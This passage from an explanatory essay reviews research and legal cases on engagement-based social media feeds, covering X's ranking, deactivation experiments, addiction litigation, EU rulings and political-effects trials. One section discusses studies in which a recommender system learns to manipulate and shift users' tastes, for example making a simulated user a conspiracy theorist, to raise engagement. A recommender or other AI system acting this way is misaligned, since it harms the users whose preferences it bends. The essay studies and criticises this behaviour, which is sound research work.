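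The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-based timeline while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, what emotions its author expressed and what emotions it made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether it was hostile to the other side. Some people took part more than once, which gave 1,730 completed surveys.

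The table gives the main effects of engagement-based ranking compared with the chronological timeline. The effects are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much users' averages varied in the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
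| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues expected the engagement-based timeline to leave readers happier and less angry, because a company that tests its ranking on whether users return should favour pleasant content. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Of the political tweets in the engagement-based timeline, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one.

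The results on what people want are mixed. In each timeline, users did not want 13% of the tweets. Among political tweets, they did not want 22% of those the algorithm picked and 16% of those in the chronological timeline. But they rated the engagement-based timeline slightly higher overall and its political tweets lower, so they must have rated its non-political tweets higher. The published averages imply that roughly a quarter of the tweets were political. If so, users wanted about 68% of the non-political tweets in the engagement-based timeline and about 63% of those in the chronological one.

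The defence of engagement is therefore fairly strong for jokes, sport and hobbies, but poor for politics. Even outside politics, though, the algorithm outperformed a weak baseline, a chronological timeline, which favours whoever posts most often. The accounts that appeared most in that timeline were Reuters and the New York Times, which post all day.

The political tweets were angrier and more hostile, but users may also have had other reasons to dislike them. For left-leaning users, the algorithm raised the right-leaning share of political tweets from 8% to 16%. Some of the dissatisfaction may be annoyance at hearing from the other side, which is not obviously a harm.

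It is also uncertain whether Twitter was ranking purely by engagement. Its owner, Elon Musk, appeared 1,387 times in the engagement-based timelines, filling about 8% of the places, compared with 151 times in the chronological ones. While the study was under way, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had artificially boosted his tweets, which Musk denied.

The participants were paid crowd workers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated only the tweets at the top of each timeline at a single point in time. They also rated every one of those tweets, while people scrolling normally skip most. GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results when it judged the tweets' content instead, so the finding about anger and hostility does not depend on the participants' own political sensitivities.

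### How X ranks posts now

Twitter has since become X, and X has replaced the ranking system that the audit measured. X reports that it has removed every hand-built feature and most rules of thumb, and now uses a model based on Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to estimate relevance. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, the system finds posts from outside a user's network using the last 128 posts the user engaged with. X has made the ranked "For You" feed the default for everyone, though users can still switch to a "Following" feed.

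X still ranks posts by predicted engagement. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that in August 2026 X released much more of its code, including the weights on each action, but withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists the weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, −43 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for a report.

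Pressing the "not interested" button is a form of stated preference. It carries far more weight in the score than a like, but that weight is multiplied by the predicted chance of a press, which is tiny because few people use the button. Suppose that users do not want 22% of political posts, as in the audit, and that they press the button on one unwanted post in a hundred. The average chance of a press is then 0.22%, which lowers a post's score by about 0.09 points. A 2% chance of a reply, whether friendly or angry, raises it by 0.10.

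According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, Musk has since announced one model that better predicts how long someone will look at a post and another that looks for posts people read to the end. Finishing a long post is perhaps better evidence of interest than a like. But viewing time is also a passive signal of the kind the impulsive self produces, and an argument can hold a reader's attention as well as an explanation can. X has not disclosed how much weight these models will have, and nobody has independently verified Musk's claim that time spent on X is growing exponentially, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*. The percentages from 2023 cannot be assumed to hold for the new feed, where they could be higher or lower.

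### Paying people to leave

Another way to test the defence is to take the product away. If people use Facebook because it makes their lives better, they should feel worse without it.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections, and compared them with a randomly chosen control group. Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their scores on an index of well-being that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 54th percentile. They also knew less about the news.

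*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), also by Allcott and colleagues, reports a much larger pair of experiments, with about 35,000 users, before the 2020 presidential election. The experiments compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who deactivated them for only the first week. Six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and six weeks off Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women under 25.

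These effects are small, and they are based on self-reports from people who knew they had given something up and may have expected to feel better. They still cast doubt on the idea that people who spend an hour a day on a platform benefit in proportion to that time. Before the 2018 experiment, the median user wanted about $100 to stay off Facebook for four weeks, even though staying off it made people slightly happier.

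One explanation is that people value things other than their mood. They may want to follow the news or hear about a friend's party, and accept a little more anxiety in exchange. The fall in news knowledge fits this explanation. Another is that they were mistaken about what they would miss. Several weeks after the 2018 experiment ended, those who had left were still using Facebook's mobile app about a fifth less than the control group, and they asked for less money to give it up again. Someone whose original choice was well informed would have had little reason to change it. Habit may also account for some of the difference.

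Bursztyn and colleagues' results suggest that these experiments could understate the benefit of a world without the product. Someone who leaves Facebook by herself misses out because her friends still organise their lives on it. If everyone left, she would miss out on less, but any benefit from Facebook keeping people in touch would also shrink. Many of the TikTok users preferred to leave together, and an experiment that deactivates individual accounts cannot detect that preference. It also cannot separate the effect of the ranking from that of the rest of the product.

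### Ranking by what people say

If behaviour is an unreliable guide, a platform could rank by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by pooling each person's tweets from both timelines, about twenty in all, and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting timeline contained less anger, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one, and more happiness.

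Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and with them the attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and readers felt no better about their opponents than they did after reading the engagement-based timeline. A platform that gave people what they asked for might therefore show them more of what they already believe.

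The simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and engagement-based ranking had selected half of them. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. Many tweets were tied because the survey allowed only three answers (yes, no and indifferent). When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and users' exposure to their own side did not rise. Breaking ties this way may be the right decision, but it adds a value that users had not been asked about, so the tweets are no longer ranked by stated preference alone.

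Surveys are also expensive. The audit paid $10 for about half an hour's work, or roughly 50 cents a tweet. The average X user sees 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today, so paying users 50 cents for every post they see would cost at least $10 per user per day. Unpaid surveys reach fewer people, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Respondents can also give answers that flatter themselves. For example, someone may say he wants documentaries because he would like to be the sort of person who watches them.

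The paternalism objection is that a platform should not decide which of a user's selves is the real one. After a ten-hour shift, a nurse may watch an hour of cooking videos and later tell a survey that it was a waste of time. Her answer may be mistaken, since she may have needed the rest and feel embarrassed about it. Kleinberg and colleagues simply adopt the reflective self's point of view. That is reasonable for the guest who hopes somebody will move the chips, but less so for a person who judges themselves too harshly on reflection.

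This objection also applies to engagement-based ranking. A feed that learns from every pause and click favours one self over another too, usually without the platform asking the user which to favour. A platform has to rank posts somehow, and it can't avoid choosing between the selves by calling one ranking method neutral.

### Combining the signals and handing over the controls

Platforms can combine behaviour with surveys by using a small number of survey answers to train a model to identify which kinds of behaviour reflect what users want. If users who reply to a post usually say they wanted to see it, and users who only linger on it often say they did not, the model can give replies more weight and lingering less, and apply those weights to the millions of posts that nobody rated. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, which uses passive engagement only to the extent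 that it predicts what people say they value.

Another method infers users' reflective preferences from when those users return. In the two-selves model, the impulsive self can prolong a session, but the reflective self decides whether to begin one, so return visits may provide information about welfare that session length does not. If two people each watch forty videos in one sitting, and one opens the app every evening while the other stays away for a fortnight, the one who stayed away probably regretted the session. The inference is weaker if people open the app out of habit or fear of missing out.

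Moving away from engagement-based ranking need not make a feed less enjoyable. In a trial described by Northwestern University (2026), a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters reduced users' exposure to toxic content but not their enjoyment of the platform.

User controls are the most direct answer to the charge of paternalism, because they let people decide whether a feed should follow their impulses or their considered preferences. Most existing controls are crude. Platforms let people clear their history, switch personalisation off or mark a post as unwanted, but rarely let them set how much each signal counts.

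For *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues built a mock-up of TikTok with finer controls. Sliders set how heavily the feed weighed a person's demographics, searches, past behaviour, declared interests and friends. Another setting made the feed rely more on recent or on older behaviour, and a diary showed users how their actions had changed what they saw. The researchers guided 19 people through the mock-up and interviewed them. The participants wanted more influence over their feeds and found that the features helped them understand the recommendations.

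Nineteen people tried a mock-up because a researcher asked them to, so the study cannot show how many people would open the settings unprompted. The limited evidence on real use suggests that few would. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, whether through surveys or buttons such as "Do not recommend", and few teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature.

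People leave a feed's settings alone for many reasons, including not knowing that the settings exist. A defender of engagement could take this behaviour as a sign that people are content with their feeds, but it does not show that they are. On X, users get the ranked feed unless they find the chronological one and switch to it, so people who have never thought about the choice get the ranked feed. X would have to ask users whether they are satisfied.

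## Compulsive use and liability for addictive design

Heavy use of a feed can reflect a strong preference or a loss of agency, and it isn't possible to tell which from the number of hours alone. A dance student might plan to watch three hours of choreography a day and be glad she did. If she had meant to watch for only twenty minutes and regularly failed to stop when she wanted to, she would have lost some agency.

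People often describe use they regret as an addiction when it may be only a habit or a self-control problem. With a habit, past use makes present use more likely, as when a commuter opens the same app at the same bus stop every morning. Many habits are harmless. A person has a self-control problem when she does more of something than she would have chosen in advance. A diagnosis of addiction requires a lasting loss of control and continued use despite serious harm to health, work or relationships. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual includes gambling and gaming disorders but no social media disorder. A self-control problem reduces agency even if no doctor would diagnose an addiction.

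### Measuring habit and self-control

In 2020 the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a randomised experiment to detect habits and self-control problems separately (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). They recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on the participants' phones that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered a randomly chosen group a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. That drop shows only that people respond to money, but what happened after the payments stopped is evidence of habit formation. If past use had no influence on present use, people should have gone straight back to their old levels. Instead, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks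 after that.

Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits on their own future use, without being paid to. The limits they set reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Someone who expects to stop when she has had enough gains nothing from a limit, so these participants evidently expected to use the apps more than they wanted to. Limits are evidence only of the problems people know they have, and Allcott and colleagues found that participants were partly unaware of theirs.

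Estimating how much use self-control problems cause requires a model. In a simplified version, a person's daily minutes $x_t$ in each three-week period depend on her minutes in the period before:

$$x_t = a + \gamma + \eta\, x_{t-1}$$

Here $a$ is the use she would choose in advance if she had no habit, $\gamma$ is the extra use that temptation adds in the moment, and $\eta$ is the strength of the habit. Her use settles at $(a+\gamma)/(1-\eta)$. If $a = 60$, $\gamma = 27$ and $\eta = 0.4$, she uses the apps for 145 minutes a day, compared with 100 without temptation. Temptation adds 27 of the extra 45 minutes directly and the other 18 by strengthening the habit. Together they make up 31% of her total use.

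These numbers are illustrative, but 31% is also the share of social media use that Allcott and colleagues attributed to self-control problems using their fuller model. The participants seemed to benefit from cutting down, and Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* reports that they were less likely to lose sleep or use their phones to procrastinate.

The estimate supports both sides. If it is right, users would rather have spent nearly a third of the time that platforms record as engagement on something else, but not the rest. The estimate also depends on the model and comes from adults who agreed to let researchers track their phones during the first months of a pandemic. It excludes children, who are at the centre of the lawsuits, and can't show which app features cause the problem.

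### How design affects the decision to stop

Lawyers and regulators blame compulsive use mostly on infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. Infinite scroll keeps loading new posts, so the user never reaches the end of a page, where she might have asked herself whether to go on. Autoplay starts the next video unless she stops it, so she no longer has to act to keep watching.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, both features would raise $p$, the chance that the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. If a redesign raised $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9, the average number of items she views after losing interest, $p/(1-p)$, would rise from one to nine.

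Notifications influence the decision to start. Although the reflective self makes that decision in the model, a platform that sends an alert during homework chooses when she must make it. She may want an alert about a friend's message, but one about a stranger's popular video, timed for when she usually gives in, is harder to defend as a service.

Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, adds that users can't predict which scroll will bring a good video or which post will attract likes. She compares this to a slot machine, where unpredictable rewards make people more likely to repeat an action. The comparison is plausible but proves little by itself, since people also open newspapers and answer the telephone without knowing what they will get. The features also have ordinary uses. Autoplay, for example, may be useful to someone listening to music while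 cooking.

### The K.G.M. trial

A young woman from California, whom court papers call K.G.M., sued Meta and YouTube over these features. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said the apps had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Her suit was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide more than 1,600 similar ones, according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Meta, YouTube responsible for California teen’s addiction to social media*.

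Her lawyers argued that the apps were defectively designed. A federal law known as Section 230 largely protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, so the lawyers challenged how the companies had built the apps. Under this theory, a video that is harmless by itself can still be part of a harmful product if the product makes it unusually hard to stop watching.

The jurors saw an internal Meta document that read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to a second document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, even though its minimum age was 13 (Free Press Journal, *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*, 2026). These documents are strong evidence that Meta wanted young users and knew it had them, but much weaker evidence that the app made those users ill.

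The companies disputed causation. They questioned whether "social media addiction" is scientifically valid and suggested that alleged abuse by K.G.M.'s parents had caused her difficulties, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial*. YouTube pointed out that her use had declined as she got older. Zuckerberg testified that people use a product more if a company makes it better, but in the two-selves model they also use it more if it is harder to put down.

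On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligent design and for failing to warn users of the risks. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors were not unanimous. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, which makes Meta's share $4.2 million and YouTube's $1.8 million.

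In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed, and YouTube had joined it by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

### What a verdict can establish

The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in harming one person, K.G.M. California does not require a unanimous jury in a civil case, so the verdict shows that most of the twelve jurors were persuaded after hearing weeks of testimony from both sides. They did not estimate how many other teenagers the apps harm, how large the average effect is, or how much of K.G.M.'s distress would have remained if Instagram had lacked autoplay.

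A study of 10,000 teenagers, by contrast, may estimate an average effect well without showing whether an app harmed a particular girl. The verdict and a study that finds a small average effect can therefore both be correct.

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that digital technology has a large average effect on adolescents' well-being. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Even that link need not be causal, because unhappiness may lead teenagers to use their phones more, or a difficult home may cause both. The US National Academies concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health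 across the population.

Teenagers also differ in how they react to social media. Ine Beyens and colleagues repeatedly questioned 63 Dutch adolescents over a week for *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020). After passively browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. A rule that restricts everyone's feed would therefore restrict many teenagers who seem to enjoy theirs. The study was small and measured momentary feelings, so it can't establish long-term effects.

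People who worry about social media can cite the same variation as evidence for their view. If an app lowered the well-being of one teenager in twenty by one standard deviation and left the others unaffected, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. But in a country with ten million teenage users, half a million would be seriously worse off. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt also argues that the harm falls on whole peer groups, because a girl who stays offline still has friends who are on their phones. Studies that compare heavy and light users within one generation would miss most of that harm. This makes his claim harder to test, because comparisons between generations would also reflect other changes in teenagers' lives over the same years.

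The deactivation experiments avoided reverse causation and found small average benefits from deactivating, but their participants were adults. The evidence is compatible with serious harm to a minority of young users, but it does not show how large that minority is or how much of the harm is due to engagement-based ranking.

### New Mexico's order against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta separately over child safety. On 24 March, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury found that the company had misrepresented how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users, and ordered it to pay $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury and ruled on 6 August that the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers things like polluted waterways. Hay, Knauth and Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New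 Mexico*, report that Meta denied having interfered with any public right, objected that the case left out the other apps teenagers use, and said it would appeal.

Biedscheid wrote that the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that damage teenagers' health and safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm and imposed five years of restrictions. Meta must hide like counts from users under 18, pause their notifications at night and during school hours, and limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*.

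The limit of ninety hours a month will probably affect only the heaviest users, because it equals three hours a day, about four times the average Meta had projected for Instagram in 2026. Biedscheid ordered no changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. He repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech as reasons he could not, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Meta may therefore keep optimising for engagement, within the limits on hours and notifications.

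### Is a personalised feed speech?

Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, had taken a different view of the First Amendment a day earlier. The state's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to one hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what to recommend is a form of expression, and asked Davila to suspend these rules while their challenge continued.

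Davila refused to block the law on 5 August. Stanciuc (2026) reports his reasoning in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. Davila agreed that moderation can be expressive, since a platform that removes posts about self-harm makes a moral judgement. But he reasoned that a platform shows someone cat videos because a model predicts that she will watch them, which requires no judgement by the company about their merit. He called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Later that month he again declined to block the law, according to Field (2026), in *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Both decisions are preliminary.

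The word "perceived" matters because a feed based on what users do can still fail to show them what they want, as the Twitter audit found with political tweets. Davila's distinction is also open to challenge, since an editor who puts a cat on a magazine's cover because cats sell is still exercising a right to publish.

Teenagers have speech rights of their own. In *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the law stops teenagers from receiving recommended posts by other users. A gay teenager in a small town, for example, may not know which accounts to look for and may be afraid to ask his parents for permission to receive recommendations. The law will also affect adults, because platforms will have to assess whether each user is a minor.

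### Europe's demands on TikTok and Meta

The European Commission has gone further than either American judge in asking for changes to the product. It enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications put users into an "autopilot mode". It suggested TikTok phase out infinite scroll and introduce effective breaks, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The Commission made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram in July, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

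In November the Commission issued preliminary findings on the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image receives more and more of them. The Commission also found that TikTok gave viewing time priority over users' requests to see less of something. Among other remedies, it proposed that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos and give explicit preferences more weight, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*. That would change what the feed is optimised for as well as the features around it. TikTok also rejected these findings, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover only if it confirms them.

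In November, the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would let people of any age turn off features such as autoplay. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that several members of the European Parliament want these features off by default, because a switch hidden in the settings leaves the responsibility with the user. The low uptake of Instagram's "Take a Break" feature among teenagers supports their argument. But adults in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues used time limits when researchers offered them, so a switch might work better if platforms had to show users the choice.

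## Whether feeds change beliefs and increase political hostility

Being able to turn off autoplay does little for a user if the feed has already changed what she wants to watch. Agency includes the capacity to form one's own tastes and political opinions, and people pick these up from what they read. A feed could therefore weaken its users' agency even while giving them what they have come to want.

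### How a system gains by changing its users

A recommender system, the software that fills a feed, can raise engagement by finding items a user already likes or by changing her tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses "induced preference shift" to mean a change in users' tastes caused by the system. It gives two reasons why some tastes are easier to satisfy. The platform may have more content for them, and people with one strong taste tend to engage more than people with mild ones.

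Suppose a woman opens a video app on two days, and each day it shows her either local news or clips about a feud between two politicians. At first she would watch six minutes of news or four minutes of the feud. A day of watching the feud draws her in, so the next day she would watch ten minutes of it but only two minutes of news. A system that maximises each day's viewing separately shows her news twice and gets 12 minutes. A system that maximises the two-day total shows her the feud twice and gets 14 minutes, because the four minutes it gains on the second day outweigh the two it loses on the first.

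If minutes also measure how much she values each video, her old and new tastes disagree about which plan was better:

| Plan | Minutes watched | Value by her original tastes | Value by her changed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| News on both days | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Feud on both days | 14 | 8 | 20 |

If past users who watched one feud clip came back for more, a system trained on their records to maximise long-run viewing can learn to show other users a first clip, even if nobody at the company intends this.

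A system gains more reward from this kind of influence when it plans further ahead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows Bob conspiracies and gains 100 at each later step, so showing them raises its total only if it plans at least three steps ahead. Rewarding return visits instead of long sessions would lengthen the system's planning horizon, and so could strengthen its incentive to influence users this way.

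If the horizon is shortened to the next click, the system will serve clickbait, because its objective doesn't include the trust it loses later. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

The 2022 paper tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes could drift. One system maximised immediate engagement, another maximised long-term engagement, and a third also maximised long-term engagement but was penalised for changing users' tastes. The researchers then scored the items each system showed in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

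| System | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system produced the most engagement but did worst on the other two measures. It had shifted users towards tastes that made their choices easier to predict. The penalty prevented most of this shift. Carroll and colleagues describe engagement with the penalty as slightly lower, but it is about 30% below that of the unpenalised system.

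These results show that a system can have an incentive to manipulate users and can act on it. They are not evidence that any real feed does so, because the researchers built a setting to reward manipulation and assumed that users drift towards tastes that the feed will satisfy.

A field experiment on a short-video platform provides some evidence of a feedback loop. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that promoting certain content raised late-night engagement by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. The effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended because users' responses had retrained the recommender, changing what it showed them. But Luo and colleagues attribute this to existing demand that the system had not detected before, rather than to a change in the users themselves.

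### Which changes are illegitimate

The woman in the example ends up enjoying her feed, so judged by her new tastes, the system benefited her. The same numbers could describe a physics series that bored her on Monday and fascinated her by Tuesday, and most people would call that influence education. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematical structure of a case may not show whether the influence was acceptable.

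They compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count when preferences change, and all eight had serious flaws. A system that serves people's original preferences holds them to those preferences. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial views would encourage his unhealthy habits of thought even if he was about to question them. A system that serves people's final preferences may do anything to them as long as they end up pleased. A system that aims only for how users would have changed without it would not try to help them do better than that, though this standard sounds fairer.

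Under the most cautious rule, a system may do only what every version of the person would prefer to its doing nothing. This would allow a tutor whose pupils are glad of the lessons both before and after. But in Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies the rule, and the same is true of many cases where a person's earlier and later selves disagree. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers need some view about which changes are good.

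Another approach is to ask people how they want their preferences to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that people care about what causes their preferences to change as well as what those preferences become. Someone may be happy to grow fond of opera by going with a friend, but object to a feed that gave her a taste for political feuds because they kept her scrolling longer. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, similarly distinguish permissible changes from manipulation.

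This test fits the definition of agency better than the others, because it depends on whether a person accepts how she came to hold her values. It is hard to apply to a feed because users rarely know what the system is doing, and their views about acceptable influence can shift along with their other views. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that outside researchers can seldom get access to the systems, which makes manipulation difficult to establish. One modest suggestion in the paper is that Facebook could ask people how much time they would want to spend on the site next month and take the answer into account.

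Users are not helpless either. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who notice that their opinions are drifting and click less. Leaving out the influence of friends, a user who clicks on a recommendation $u$ updates her opinion $x$ to

$$x_k = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u,$$

where $x_0$ is the opinion she started with. Let $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and suppose she starts at 0 and the feed keeps recommending content at 1. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at 0.375. If she stops clicking, it returns to 0. In the full model she remains exposed to the feed indirectly, through friends who still click.

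The model's optimistic result comes from assuming that a user's opinions return to their starting point once the content stops, and that she remembers what that starting point was. A field trial on X suggests that the first assumption does not always hold.

### Switching the algorithm off and on

The largest tests of feeds and political attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, when Meta worked with academic researchers. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

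Other trials in the same collaboration reduced the amount of content from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts. Neither change affected attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Andrew Guess, one of the researchers. These results are strong evidence against the view that feed algorithms are a major cause of political division.

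All of these trials took something away from people who had used the ranked feed for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both removing the ranked feed and adding it. X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could run the trial without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and then surveyed 4,965 of them. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand.

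Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people's political opinions more conservative. An index of all the questions on policy and current news shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. For example, 41% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on opinions. Neither switch affected party loyalty, affective polarisation or well-being.

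The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while those from news organisations were 58% less common.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people followed. Users who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts the algorithm had shown them. Following an account also puts its posts in the chronological feed. By the end of the trial, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use therefore still sees posts from many of the accounts she found through it.

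This may be why the Meta trials found no change in political opinions. Both groups in those trials had spent years choosing accounts with the algorithm's help, and a few months of chronological order did not undo those choices. Polarisation needs no such explanation because the two sets of trials agree on it. Switching the algorithm on did not raise polarisation on X either.

The result on opinions depends on only 1,206 participants who began on the chronological feed, which they had chosen over X's default. They were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the other participants. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that these users may also differ in ways the study could not measure, such as a desire for control. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to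 test this reliably. The study also covered only one platform at one time, and a feed that promoted liberal activists might shift opinions in the other direction.

Users can shift to the right without losing agency. People change their minds when they meet new arguments, and these users decided for themselves whom to follow. The worry is how the new sources reached them. Posts in the ranked feed had about five times as many likes and comments as those in the chronological feed, and far fewer came from news organisations. The trial did not measure whether users would accept this as a way of forming their views.

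### Changing which posts come first

A chronological feed removes the ranking but still shows many hostile posts. A more direct test of their effect is to keep the ranked feed and change where those posts appear in it.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the order of posts in participants' X feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their software intercepted each feed in the browser. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or hostility to democracy, and the software moved them up or down before the page appeared. The trial lasted ten days and had 1,256 participants.

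Feelings towards the other party changed by about two points on a 100-point "feeling thermometer", where 0 is very cold and 100 very warm. People who saw less of this content became warmer, and people who saw more became colder. Because the effect appeared in both directions, it is much harder to attribute to chance or to the novelty of a modified feed. This is good evidence that hostile posts cause some hostility, at least while people are reading them.

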